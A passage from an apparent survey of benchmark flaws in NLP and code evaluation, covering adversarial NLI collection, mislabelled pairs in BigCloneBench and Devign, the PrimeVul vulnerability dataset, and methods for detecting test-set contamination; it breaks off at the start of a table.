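Organisers can ask people to write examples that a current model gets wrong, instead of cleaning a finished dataset. Adversarial NLI (ANLI), from 2020, uses this method. A writer sees a premise and a label, writes a hypothesis to fit them and learns at once whether the model got it wrong. Other people check the label. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) describes three increasingly difficult rounds, with the new examples added to the model's training data after each one. Dynabench, a website that Facebook's AI researchers opened in 2020, extended the method to other tasks and made it a continuing process.

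A writer who relies on an obvious habit, such as using "nobody", will rarely fool a model that has learned that habit. ANLI seems to require more than SNLI. Replacing the sentences with graphs of the simple statements they contain, as the 2026 study did, lowered accuracy by 1.9 points on SNLI but by 9 to 14 on ANLI, so details missing from the graphs matter much more in ANLI. Adding 600,000 training pairs from MNLI and another standard dataset raised the ANLI score by only 0.6 points.

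Gardner and colleagues object that having a model in the loop skews the data towards that model's failures, because writers look for its weak spots and a different model may have different ones. The resulting mix of examples reflects neither ordinary language nor a planned selection of linguistic phenomena. They therefore wrote their contrast sets without consulting a model. An expert needed one to three minutes per edit for most of the ten datasets, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples.

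The objection matters when comparing models. ANLI's writers were trying to fool models of the BERT family, so BERT scores low partly because of how the data was collected. The large lead Madaan and colleagues found for the bigger Llama and Mistral models may therefore overstate their advantage. Yet in 2024 those models still scored no higher than 70% on ANLI's third round, although nobody had written the examples to fool them, so much of ANLI's difficulty was evidently not specific to BERT.

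### Artifacts in data written by language models

Researchers now often use language models instead of crowd workers to write examples. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the same captions and nearly the same instructions as SNLI's workers. They trained BERT to predict the labels from the hypotheses alone. The table gives the scores from their earlier paper, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024). The last column shows how often Proebsting and Poliak agreed with the labels of 300 pairs.

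| Who wrote the hypotheses | BERT accuracy, hypothesis only | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 72 | 92.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 86 | 83.7 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 91 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4 | 96 | 94.3 |

GPT-4's labels were about as accurate as the crowd workers', but its hypotheses contained much stronger clues to the label. "Swimming in a pool" appears in over 10,000 of its contradictions, which is more than a fifth of them if contradictions make up a third of its 133,629 training pairs. A simple classifier that used just ten words scored above 60% on each model-written dataset, but on SNLI it barely did better than always guessing the most common label.

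The models wrote hypotheses in similar ways to people. They used general words for entailment, added purposes or feelings for neutral sentences, and contradicted an activity by naming another one. BERT trained only on SNLI's hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, higher than on SNLI's own. Copying does not explain this well, because the models' sentences shared few words with SNLI's. However, some of the words that predicted the label came from the worked example in the prompt, such as "couch" for contradictions in Mistral's data. The same example had apparently influenced the human writers too.

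All these models date from 2023, and Proebsting and Poliak deliberately left their output unfiltered. Newer models may write more varied sentences, and dataset builders usually filter model output. But a hypothesis-only classifier exposed a problem in GPT-4's data that a check for correct labels would have missed.

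## Wrong labels and ill-posed tasks in code datasets

Labels in code datasets are often wrong, whereas most of SNLI's are right, even though they can be guessed from the writers' habits. Lu and colleagues took most of CodeXGLUE's answers from work that programmers had done for other purposes. Researchers later checked two of the suite's datasets by hand, BigCloneBench for clone detection and Devign for defect detection, and found many errors in both. The code that Devign gives a model also often lacks the information needed to determine the answer.

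### Four types of code clone

A code clone is a pair of similar pieces of code. Programmers create many clones by copying and pasting, and if the original has a bug, they must fix it in every copy too. *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* (Svajlenko and Roy, 2020) describes four types of clone. The table gives an invented clone of each type for the line `for (int p : prices) sum += p;`, where `sum` starts at 0.

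| Type | What may differ | Clone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spacing, layout and comments | `for (int p : prices) sum += p; // add up` |
| 2 | Also names and fixed values | `for (int c : costs) total += c;` |
| 3 | Also some added, removed or changed statements | `for (int c : costs) { total += c; n++; }` |
| 4 | The code looks different but does the same job | `sum = IntStream.of(prices).sum();` |

Clone types 1 and 2 are well defined, but researchers disagree about how similar two pieces of code must be to count as type 3. Type 4 is also unclear. For example, bubble sort and merge sort both sort a list but work in different ways, and Svajlenko and Roy leave open whether they are clones.

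### How BigCloneBench made its pairs

Svajlenko, Roy and others built BigCloneBench to measure how many known clones a detection tool finds. According to Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025), in *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection*, they worked as follows:

1. They chose 43 common functionalities, such as "Copy File", and gave each a brief description and one or more example methods.
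2. They searched about 25,000 open-source Java projects for methods that might contain each functionality. The search terms for "Copy File" included `getChannel` and `transferFrom`.
3. Judges looked at one method at a time and decided whether it contained the functionality. A method qualified even if it also performed unrelated tasks.
4. A program paired each accepted method with every other method accepted for the same functionality, and labelled all these pairs as true clones.
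5. A program sorted the pairs into types by comparing their text. Pairs that shared less than half of their lines or tokens went into a group called "weakly type 3 or type 4".

The fourth step pairs every accepted method with every other, so n methods produce n(n − 1)/2 pairs labelled as true clones. The 3,090 methods for "Copy File" produce 4,772,505. Nobody checked whether the two methods in a pair did the same thing. The weakly similar group contains 95.3% of the 8.9 million pairs labelled true.

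BigCloneBench contains a method that uploads a file to an FTP server. Its judges accepted the method for both "Copy File" and "Connect to FTP Server", so the benchmark treats it as a clone of every other method accepted for either functionality. For 88% of the methods, only one judge decided the label. Where several judges labelled the same method, they disagreed in 14.5% of cases.

### How many of the pairs are wrong

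Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul drew 406 weakly similar pairs at random from the 43 functionalities, and each judged all of them separately. They counted two methods as functionally similar if both perform the same task or achieve the same result and that shared task is the main purpose of both. After discussing the 42 pairs they disagreed on, they accepted only 27 of the 406 as clones. Weighting each functionality by its share of the weakly similar pairs, they estimate that 93.9% of these pairs are mislabelled (95% confidence interval 91.5% to 96.2%).

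The estimate depends on their definition. In one rejected pair, both methods create a ZIP archive, but one archives the files in a folder and the other builds a package for a particular application. Someone searching for all code that creates ZIP files might accept that pair. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul acknowledge that a looser definition would give a lower error rate, but point out that BigCloneBench's creators define type 4 clones as code that implements the same functionality.

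The researchers' strictness is unlikely to explain most of the errors. Even if all 42 disputed pairs count as clones, the estimate is 84.4%. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the pairs with the general definition of similarity, but without the rule about the main purpose, it labelled only 21 of them as clones.

Many methods did not meet BigCloneBench's own standard. Both researchers found that 219 of the 779 different methods in the sample lacked the labelled functionality altogether. For example, the judges had accepted two methods as implementations of "Transpose a Matrix", but one calculates distances between points and the other generates a random graph.

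Pairing the methods compounded these errors. Both researchers agreed that the stated functionality was the main purpose of 189 methods, or 24% of the sample. If a pair is right only when both its methods are, about 6% of pairs (0.24²) will be right. This estimate is rough because the researchers sampled pairs rather than methods.

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul also reviewed 179 papers that use BigCloneBench and judged that the errors could weaken the claims of 128. Some of the 128 also test their methods on other datasets, so the reviewers do not say that all of them are wrong. They left out 11 papers whose tools found few of the weakly similar pairs, because they judged that those tools had not learned the faulty labels.

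They criticise the use of the weakly similar pairs to train or test models that are supposed to recognise what code does. They did not assess BigCloneBench's original use, but they say it has made valuable contributions to research on textual clones for more than a decade, and they see no problem with its type 1 and type 2 pairs. Most of the weakly similar pairs are not clones under their definition, so a conventional tool that misses most of them may be better than its score suggests.

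### CodeXGLUE's altered copy

CodeXGLUE contains a modified version of an early BigCloneBench release with ten functionalities. That release had 258,574 false pairs, while CodeXGLUE's version has 1,170,339. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul found no explanation of where the additional pairs came from. CodeXGLUE's version also lists 561,521 true pairs, of which only 336,090 are unique.

The extra false pairs probably come from assuming that methods with different functionalities are never clones. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul found one "Download From Web" method in false pairs with methods from all the other functionalities in the early release. BigCloneBench's labels do not support this assumption. For example, judges accepted 19 methods for both "Copy Directory" and "Copy File", and at least 77 of the "Copy Directory" methods call a method named `copyFile`.

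CodeBERT has an F1 of 94 to 96 on this dataset. A program that called every pair a clone would have an F1 of about 49, if the test set has the same mix of labels as the whole dataset, so CodeBERT has learned to predict the labels well. But if most pairs get their label from whether the two methods share a functionality tag, a model can score highly by sorting methods into ten topics, without comparing what they do in detail.

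POJ-104, the suite's other clone detection dataset, has much better labels. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul measured how often a code similarity model scored a pair labelled as clones above a pair labelled as non-clones. The model did this almost every time on POJ-104 but only 75% of the time on BigCloneBench. BigCloneBench could also be harder, so this comparison supports the manual check but can't replace it.

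### Names as clues

Programmers choose names that describe what code does, so a model may recognise a method's topic from its names alone. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul describe an experiment by Yu and colleagues (2022), who trained a simple linear model to detect clones in BigCloneBench by matching only the names in two methods. It did about as well as three leading neural networks, whose F1 scores fell by 16% to 27% when Yu and colleagues replaced the names with neutral ones.

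This is good evidence that a model can score highly on BigCloneBench without analysing how code works. It is less clear how the networks would do with correct labels, because nearly all of the true pairs in the experiment came from the weakly similar group. The dataset's second step may also have strengthened the clue, because it searched for methods that contain particular words.

Lu and colleagues found a similar dependence in code search. One description in their test reads "Scans through a string for substrings matched some patterns". The right function is called `matchall` and has the inputs `text` and `patterns`, so even someone who cannot program might pick it out. They replaced programmers' function and variable names, so `matchall` became `func` and `text` became `arg0`.

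Renaming does not change how the code works, and the library function `re.findall` keeps its name, so it still offers a hint. On the Python part of CodeSearchNet, renaming cut CodeBERT's mean reciprocal rank from 0.869 to 0.507 and RoBERTa's from 0.809 to 0.419. Lu and colleagues therefore tested models on renamed code in AdvTest.

Whether names are a shortcut depends on what the score is meant to measure. The higher score is more relevant to searching a normal project, where names are usually accurate and a developer would want the search tool to use them. The renamed test is more relevant to a claim that a model understands what code does, but it may exaggerate the model's weakness, because AdvTest's training data keeps the original names and the model has had little practice with functions full of placeholders.

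### How Devign got its labels

Devign draws on the revision histories of two C projects, QEMU and FFmpeg. Keyword searches found commits (recorded sets of changes) that seemed to fix security problems, and people then checked them. Devign labels the earlier version of every function that such a commit changed as "vulnerable".

A fix often changes functions that were not vulnerable. Suppose a function can write past the end of a buffer, and a programmer fixes it by adding a parameter for the buffer's size. Every function that calls it must now supply that size, so the commit changes them all, and they all get the label "vulnerable".

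Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (*Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, 2023) checked 70 functions labelled vulnerable in Devign and judged 80% of the labels correct. Risse, Liu and Böhme (*Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, 2024) checked 100 and judged 47% correct. Ding, Fu and colleagues (*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, 2024) checked 50 and judged 24% correct.

The groups' different standards can explain part of these differences, which are too large to be due to chance alone. Croft and colleagues asked whether the changed lines were relevant to the reported problem and counted ambiguous cases as correct. Risse and colleagues accepted a function only if it was the source of the vulnerability, so they rejected functions that merely call a faulty one. Ding and colleagues also rejected cases where the vulnerability spans several functions.

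Risse and colleagues suggest that the gap also arises because Croft and colleagues' 80% covers functions with either label. That appears to be a mistake, because Croft and colleagues say they checked only functions labelled vulnerable.

These error rates limit the accuracy a good model can reach. About 46% of Devign's functions are labelled "vulnerable". If 47% of those labels and all the "not vulnerable" labels are correct, a perfect detector would have an accuracy of about 76%. Its accuracy would be 65% using Ding and colleagues' figure and 91% using Croft and colleagues' figure. CodeBERT scored 62% on CodeXGLUE's version, and the best published accuracy that Risse and colleagues found was 67.6%. An improvement of a few points in this range could mean that a model detects vulnerabilities better or that it has learned more of the labelling errors.

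### Lost precision and duplicates

Croft and colleagues trained a CodeBERT-based detector on Devign's original labels and ran it on their 70 checked functions. Its precision (the share of its alarms that are right) was 29% lower when measured against the corrected labels than against the original ones.

Much of this drop follows from the design. All 70 functions were originally labelled "vulnerable", so every function the detector flagged counted as correct until the labels were fixed. A program that flagged all 70 would have lost 20%. The detector's larger loss suggests that it flagged the mislabelled functions at least as readily as the others, though a sample of 70 is too small to support a stronger conclusion.

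About 10% of Devign's functions are near-copies of another function with the same label. When Croft and colleagues removed the copies that linked the training and test sets, the detector's Matthews correlation fell from 0.284 to 0.244. Ding and colleagues found that only 0.6% of the vulnerable functions in CodeXGLUE's test set have an exact copy in the training set, so most of the duplicates differ slightly.

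### PrimeVul

Ding and colleagues built a replacement dataset, PrimeVul, by combining four other collections of security fixes. They left out Devign because many of its commits had nothing to do with security. To avoid labelling every changed function as vulnerable, they accepted a function only if it met one of these conditions:

- It was the only function that the fix changed.
- The official description of the vulnerability in the US National Vulnerability Database named it.
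- That description named its file, and the fix changed no other function in the file.

In hand-checked samples, 86% of the labels from the first rule were correct, as were 92% of those from the two rules that use the database. Ding and colleagues also removed duplicates and put the oldest 80% of the data in the training set and the newest 10% in the test set, so models train only on code older than the code they are tested on.

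The table gives F1 scores for CodeBERT and StarCoder2, a newer model with seven billion parameters. BigVul is one of the four older collections.

| Trained on | Tested on | CodeBERT | StarCoder2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 62.9 | 68.3 |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 20.9 | 18.1 |

Ding and colleagues conclude that older benchmarks greatly overestimate how well these models perform. However, the fall from 68.3 to 3.1 reflects several changes at once, because the models were trained on one dataset and tested on another with different labels, fewer duplicates and newer code. The last row gives a fairer comparison, and its scores are still less than a third of those on BigVul. The experiment did not include Devign, so it does not show how far scores on CodeXGLUE's version of it would fall.

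Vulnerable functions are also rarer in PrimeVul's test set, at 2.7% compared with roughly 6% in BigVul, which lowers F1 even for a detector that works equally well on both. Suppose a detector finds 60% of vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Its F1 would be about 62 at BigVul's rate of vulnerable functions and 52 at PrimeVul's. Rarity therefore explains some of the drop, but far from all of it.

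Accuracy hides how many vulnerabilities a detector misses. CodeBERT classifies 96.9% of PrimeVul's test functions correctly, but a program that never reports a vulnerability would classify 97.3% correctly. Ding and colleagues propose a measure closer to what developers need, the share of vulnerable functions that a detector misses when it may wrongly flag at most 0.5% of the safe ones. After training on PrimeVul, CodeBERT missed 89% of the vulnerable functions under that limit.

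### Whether a function alone is enough

Correct labels do not help much if the input lacks the information needed to predict them. One function in Google's TensorFlow Lite divides by an input called `num_splits`. If that input is zero, the program crashes, which an attacker could exploit. Whether it can ever be zero depends on the code that calls the function, which the test item does not include.

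Risse and colleagues checked how common this is in Devign, BigVul and a third dataset, DiverseVul. They examined 300 functions labelled vulnerable and confirmed that 151 were. For every one of these, a reader needed information from outside the function to tell that it was vulnerable. In Devign, this was usually the function's possible inputs or the behaviour of a function it calls. They then tried to invent surrounding code that would make functions labelled safe vulnerable, and succeeded for 82 of the 90 they tried.

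They conclude that classifying single functions is not a sound way to test vulnerability detection. This is convincing for a test that demands a definite yes or no, but less convincing as a claim that functions contain no useful evidence. A division without a check for zero is more suspicious than one with a check, even if nobody can be certain without seeing the rest of the program. A tool that tells reviewers where to look first could be useful even if it can't confirm a vulnerability.

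To see how models could still score well, Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts, without word order. It reached 63.2% accuracy on Devign, slightly above the 62.1% that Lu and colleagues report for CodeBERT. On BigVul its F1 was 86, compared with 96 for the best published system. On DiverseVul its F1 was only 11, compared with 48, so word counts explain much less of the performance there.

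As with the hypothesis-only classifiers for NLI, this result does not prove that a particular model relies on such clues. Risse and colleagues acknowledge this when they report the result, but they later call the clues the only plausible explanation for the models' good scores, which goes further than their evidence.

The function-level task is nevertheless the standard one. Risse and colleagues found it in 88% of 81 papers from leading conferences and journals. Ristea, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *Direction for Detection*, surveyed 87 highly cited papers and found that 63% use methods that take a single function as input and classify it as a whole. They argue that function-level datasets encourage researchers to develop function-level methods, which create demand for more such datasets. They also found no clear rise over the years in the F1 scores reported on the three most popular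 datasets, but papers prepare the data differently, so this is only weak evidence that the methods have not improved.

### Telling a vulnerable function from its fix

Ding and colleagues also used PrimeVul for a stricter test. They give a model a vulnerable function and, separately, its fixed version, and count the answer as correct only if the model labels the first vulnerable and the second safe. The two versions share at least 80% of their text, so a model cannot succeed just by recognising code that looks risky.

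A useful baseline is a detector that ignores the code and flags any function with probability p. If it flags each version independently, the probability of each result is as follows.

| Result | Vulnerable version | Fixed version | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Flagged | Cleared | p(1 − p) |
| Reversed | Cleared | Flagged | p(1 − p) |
| Both flagged | Flagged | Flagged | p² |
| Both cleared | Cleared | Cleared | (1 − p)² |

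A detector that ignores the code has at most a 25% chance of getting a pair right, which occurs at p = 0.5. For any p, it is equally likely to reverse the pair, so subtracting the rate of reversed pairs from the rate of correct pairs gives zero. The difference therefore measures how much a model responds to the fix.

After training on PrimeVul, StarCoder2 was tested on 564 pairs, each containing a vulnerable function and its fixed version. It labelled both functions correctly in 2.3% of pairs and both incorrectly in 1.2%. That difference, about 13 pairs compared with seven, could easily be due to chance. In 88% of pairs, it labelled both functions safe.

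*A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) applied this reasoning to 68 models. They used 1,000 pairs from PrimeVul and other sources and took each model's majority answer from three attempts. The table gives their results for four models, in per cent, and adds a program that flags everything.

| Model | Correct | Reversed | Difference | Both flagged | Both cleared | F1 |
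|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4 | 3.7 | 21.7 | 53.0 | 17.9 | 66.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7 | 1.9 | 15.8 | 53.3 | 27.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7 | 11.2 | 9.5 | 44.3 | 23.7 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1 | 1.9 | 9.2 | 81.9 | 5.1 | 67.2 |
| Flags everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 66.7 |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 of the four and the fewest correct pairs. It flags both versions of most functions, so its F1 is almost the same as that of the program that flags everything. Across seven models and six sets of pairs, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how often a model flagged both versions, but only 0.16 with how often it got a pair right.

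For 37 of the 68 models, the difference between the numbers of correct and reversed pairs was too small to distinguish from zero. Qwen3-8B, a small model, got more pairs right than Claude Opus 4.8 but also reversed many more, so its verdicts were a less reliable guide to whether the code had been fixed.

Tossing a coin for each version would get 25% of pairs right, and 65 of the 68 models scored lower. This doesn't mean that those models are worse than guessing. A model tends to give both versions the same answer because they share most of their text, while a coin often gives them different answers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores well below 25%, but when it gives the two versions different answers, it is right about nine times out of ten. The same qualification applies to Ding and colleagues' remark that GPT-4 could not beat random guessing on PrimeVul's pairs.

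Cichoń and Dmitruk also looked for information in the models' internal activations (the numbers a model computes while processing code) that the models do not use in their answers. A simple classifier trained on these activations picked out the vulnerable version in 78% of pairs of nearly equal length (the median across models), compared with 64% for a classifier based on word frequencies. Its accuracy fell to about 55% when the fix had removed code instead of adding it, so it may have learned mainly to recognise added safety checks.

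Nobody has measured how well security experts do on these pairs, so it is unclear how many of them a reader could judge from the function alone. The models tested are no longer the newest, and they all answered one prompt without access to the rest of the program. The results are therefore weak evidence about AI agents that can read and run a whole project. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a system in which several agents first write down how the code is supposed to behave. It got 64% of PrimeVul's pairs right.

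Running the software also gives better labels. Of the 5,705 pairs that Cichoń and Dmitruk collected, 1,541 contain vulnerabilities that someone had reproduced by running the program. Risse and colleagues propose that detectors produce the same kind of proof, a test case that exploits the flaw in its real context. An organiser could check this test case without relying on a commit message or one judge's reading of a function, but would have to supply a working copy of the whole program for every test item.

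## Test items that models have already seen

Models can also score well on test items that were in their training data, a problem known as contamination. It happens in three ways. Organisers may put near-copies of an item in both the training set and the test set. Developers may accidentally collect test items when they gather text or code for pretraining. People may also publish worked answers, which developers then collect to train the next model.

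The part of an item that the model saw also matters. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) distinguishes training data that contain only an item's text from data that also contain its answer. For example, reading an MNLI premise in a travel guide does not teach a model which hypotheses follow from it.

### Copied code in training and test sets

Programmers often copy whole files, so a random division of public code can put one copy in the training set and another in the test set. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, searched ten public datasets for near-copies as follows:

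1. A program extracts the names and fixed values from each file.
2. It stores them in two lists, one that ignores repeats and one that counts them.
3. For each pair of files, it divides the number of shared entries by the number of entries found in either file. This is the Jaccard similarity.
4. It calls the files duplicates if the similarity is above 0.8 for the first list and 0.7 for the second.

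If two files each contain 50 distinct names and share 45 of them, their Jaccard similarity is 45/55, or 0.82. Allamanis read 200 of the flagged pairs and found that all were real duplicates. The method would miss a copy in which someone had renamed everything.

Three of the ten datasets are also in CodeXGLUE. Removing extra copies would shrink CONCODE by 68.7%, the GitHub Java Corpus by 24.8% and PY150 by 6.6%. These figures are for the original datasets. CodeXGLUE uses only part of CONCODE and about 1% of the Java corpus, so its duplication rates may differ.

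Suppose 20% of test items have a near-duplicate in the training set. A model that gets 95% of those right and 60% of the others scores 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 60 = 67, but it would score 60 on new code. A second model that gets 75% of the duplicated items and 64% of the others right scores 66.2, so it ranks lower although it is better on new code. Allamanis found that duplicates raised the scores of larger versions of a model more than those of smaller ones, so such reversals could happen in practice.

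To measure how much duplicates inflate scores, Allamanis trained models on data that contained them, then scored the models on the full test set and again without the test files that had a copy in the training set.

| Task | Metric | With copies | Without copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next JavaScript token | Accuracy | 55.1 | 49.1 |
| The same, names only | Accuracy | 17.7 | 8.6 |
| Naming JavaScript variables | Accuracy | 55.0 | 34.4 |
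| Naming Java methods | F1 | 51.0 | 44.7 |
| Describing Python functions | BLEU | 13.9 | 12.3 |

Names are affected most because many are rare, and a model is unlikely to guess a rare name unless it has seen the file.

Whether to remove duplicates depends on how people will use the model. Programmers paste copied code instead of typing it, so a code completion tool rarely has to predict such code. The variable-naming model in the table restores names in code that has been made hard to read. Its developers told Allamanis that users often submit files containing well-known libraries, so a fair test would include some copies. For most other uses, keeping all of a project's files in the same set, either training or test, helps. In one large Java dataset, this reduced the share of test files with a copy in the training set from 24.1% to 8.9%.

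### What CodeXGLUE's baselines saw in pretraining

CodeXGLUE's baseline models were trained on CodeSearchNet, which also supplies several of the suite's test sets. In *CodeSearchNet Challenge*, Husain, Wu and colleagues (2019) removed near-duplicates and split the data into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The overlap is harmless if the baselines' developers used only the training portion.

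The evidence conflicts on whether CodeBERT was trained on test functions. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020) state in a footnote to *CodeBERT* that they used only the training portion of CodeSearchNet. However, their table lists 6,452,446 functions without documentation, which is exactly the number of all functions in CodeSearchNet, and only about 4.1 million of those lack documentation. They may have copied the corpus total into the table by mistake, or they may have trained on all the code, including the test functions. Their count of documented functions is also 92% of the documented functions in the corpus, more than the training portion's 80%.

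The cloze test would be the most exposed, because its functions come from the validation and test portions and CodeBERT's pretraining included filling gaps in code. CodeBERT scored 85.66 overall, compared with 62.45 for RoBERTa. If its training data included some of the test functions, part of that lead comes from memorisation. Summarisation is safer, since code without its comments does not reveal the expected summary.

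Lu and colleagues pretrained CodeGPT on 1.1 million Python and 1.6 million Java functions. These numbers match CodeSearchNet's totals for the two languages, and the paper doesn't mention excluding the test portions. Their possible inclusion matters less than it would for CodeBERT, because the suite tests CodeGPT on PY150, the GitHub Java Corpus and CONCODE. CodeGPT could gain an advantage only from code that these datasets share with CodeSearchNet.

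Overlap between datasets can be large. *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (Hernández López, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used Allamanis's tool and found that 22.4% of CodeTrans's test items had near-copies in CodeSearchNet, compared with under 5% for BigCloneBench. CodeSearchNet contains no C#, so a model pretrained on it could have seen only the Java half of a CodeTrans pair.

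### A search of 83 code benchmarks

Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025), in *LessLeak-Bench*, looked for 83 benchmarks in the pretraining data of StarCoder, a code model from 2023. They chose it partly because its data are public. Their search had three steps:

1. A program reduced each benchmark item and each training file to a short fingerprint based on pairs of neighbouring tokens, which let it find likely matches among 1.7 trillion possible pairs.
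2. It calculated the Jaccard similarity of the likely matches and flagged those above 0.7.
3. Two programmers judged each flagged pair, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed 1,950 of about 6,700 pairs.

The average share of leaked items was 4.8% for Python benchmarks, 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++. These averages give every benchmark equal weight, so QuixBugs, a set of 40 faulty programs that had leaked completely, accounts for 2.8 of Python's 4.8 percentage points. Across all Python benchmarks, 606 of about 46,000 items had leaked, or 1.3%.

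BigCloneBench had the second-highest rate, 55.7% (508 of 912 items), and 504 of those items matched code in a single repository. StarCoder's training data therefore included the code, but the code alone would not show how BigCloneBench labelled a pair of methods. QuixBugs is a more serious case because the training data included a copy of the benchmark's repository, and the benchmark supplies the corrected programs along with the faulty ones.

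Publicly posted answers were another common source of leaks. For APPS, a set of programming problems, Zhou and colleagues found matching code in 36 repositories with "leetcode" in their names. LeetCode is a website where people practise for programming interviews, and many users publish their solutions. Zhou and colleagues report that 10.8% of APPS leaked, but their count of 108 items out of 10,000 is about 1.1%.

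The low averages are probably underestimates, because StarCoder's training examples are whole files, while many benchmark items are single functions. If a function has 50 different token pairs and the file containing it has 500, their Jaccard similarity is at most 0.1, far below the threshold. The search found no leaked items in CONCODE, for example, but it could easily have missed methods inside longer files. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic step may miss some leaks.

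### GLUE sentences in pretraining text

Google trained T5 on C4, a collection of 156 billion tokens of web text. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) searched C4 for GLUE's test sentences, ignoring capitalisation and punctuation. The table gives the percentage of these sentences they found.

| Task | First or only text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| QNLI (sentence, question) | 53.6 | 1.8 |
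| STS-B | 18.3 | 18.6 |
| MNLI (premise, hypothesis) | 15.2 | 14.2 |
| CoLA | 14.4 | – |
| SST-2 | 11.0 | – |
| RTE | 6.0 | 10.8 |
| WNLI | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| MRPC | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Much of the overlap comes from source text that the benchmarks share with C4, as the two QNLI figures show. QNLI's sentences are from Wikipedia, which C4 also contains, while crowd workers wrote its questions for the dataset. Dodge and colleagues saw no sign that C4 had picked up labelled copies of the datasets from the web.

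*Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, from November 2026, searched the public pretraining data of OLMo, a family of open models, for benchmark text. It counted only matches of at least 13 words, since a short sentence like "The man is asleep" can appear in any large corpus by coincidence. It found 21% of MNLI's premises but only 1–4% of its long hypotheses. For the first two rounds of ANLI, which use Wikipedia passages, it found over 70% of the premises. The pretraining data evidently contained much of the source text but few complete test items.

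A figure for "contamination" means little without the rule that defines a match, which can matter more than the corpus. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a Google model, flags 152 of RTE's 277 development items, or 55%, because they share at least one sequence of words with the training data. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) searched C4 for long shared passages, checked the matches by hand and found 5.2% of RTE's hypotheses there. The corpora also differ, which may explain part of the gap.

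### How researchers detect contamination

The most direct way to detect these items is to search the training data for word sequences they share with it. A program cuts a test item into overlapping runs of, say, 13 words, looks up each run in the training data and flags the item if it finds a match. This misses paraphrases and translations, and it flags items that merely quote a well-known text. It also requires access to the training data, which most companies keep secret, as *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (2023) points out.

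Without the training data, researchers can ask a model to complete a test item. *Time Travel in LLMs* (2023) does this in four steps:

1. The tester gives the model the first part of an item, its label if it has one, and the names of the dataset and the set it comes from.
2. The model writes the rest of the item.
3. The tester repeats the request without the names.
4. If the output matches the real item better when the request includes the names, the tester takes this as a sign of contamination.

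GPT-4 completed a WNLI development item word for word when the prompt named the dataset, but not when the name was left out. The prompt without the name is an important control because WNLI's second sentences mostly reuse words from the first and are easy to guess.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* tested for contamination by hiding one word in each item and asking Qwen3.8-27B to restore it. On tasks with two sentences, the model was right 43–70% of the time, but it could often copy the word from the other sentence. When the study hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to 23–35%, and no benchmark stood out. This method can also miss contamination, since a model may remember an answer without being able to recite the question.

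Other methods use the probability a model gives to a text. The simplest assumes that a model predicts text better if it was trained on it. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 1,300 items, half of them leaked, by picking the items StarCoder predicted best. Usually only 40–50% of the items they picked had leaked, no better than choosing at random. The test was hard because the items that had not leaked were ones the search had flagged as similar to training files.

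A more careful version compares a test set with reordered copies of itself. A dataset file lists its items in a fixed order, and a model trained on that file may have learned the order:

1. The tester joins the items in their published order and records the probability the model gives to the whole text.
2. The tester does the same for, say, 99 random orders.
3. If the published order has the highest probability of all, the chance of this happening without contamination is 1 in 100.

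This works only if the published order was arbitrary, because a file sorted by topic would read more naturally in that order anyway. It also misses items that the model saw separately or in another order, and it requires access to the model's probabilities.

Organisers can also put a marker string, a long random code, in every file of a benchmark. Developers can then exclude any document containing the code from training data, and a model that can reproduce it was probably trained on a marked file. But the marker does not help if someone copies the questions without it, and it cannot protect older datasets such as GLUE, whose unmarked copies are already public.

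### How much exposure raises a score

Finding test items in the training data does not show that they raised a model's score. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3, compared the model's scores on whole benchmarks with its scores on only the items that did not overlap with the training data. It flagged more than half the items as overlapping in a quarter of the benchmarks, yet most scores hardly changed when those items were excluded. On the Winograd pronoun puzzles, it flagged 45% of items, and the score on the rest was 2.6 points lower than on the full set. This implies that GPT-3 scored about six points higher on the flagged items than on the others.

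Zhou and colleagues found a much larger relative difference on APPS. The largest StarCoder model they tested solved 4.4% of leaked problems on the first attempt and 0.9% of the others. But judging from the published percentages, only about 45 test problems had leaked, and the model solved six of them in three attempts. The leaked problems would have raised its score on all 5,000 test problems by only about 0.03 percentage points. Problems with many published solutions may also be easier. The GPT-3 comparison has the same weakness, because flagged and clean items can differ in difficulty.

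Hernández López and colleagues avoided this by testing two models on the same items. They pretrained one model on 129,000 functions that included near-copies of test items and another on the same number without them. They fine-tuned each model ten times per task. The table gives the models' average scores on the overlapping items. In prefix tuning, the pretrained model stays fixed and training changes only some added inputs.

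| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning, seen | Unseen | Prefix tuning, seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
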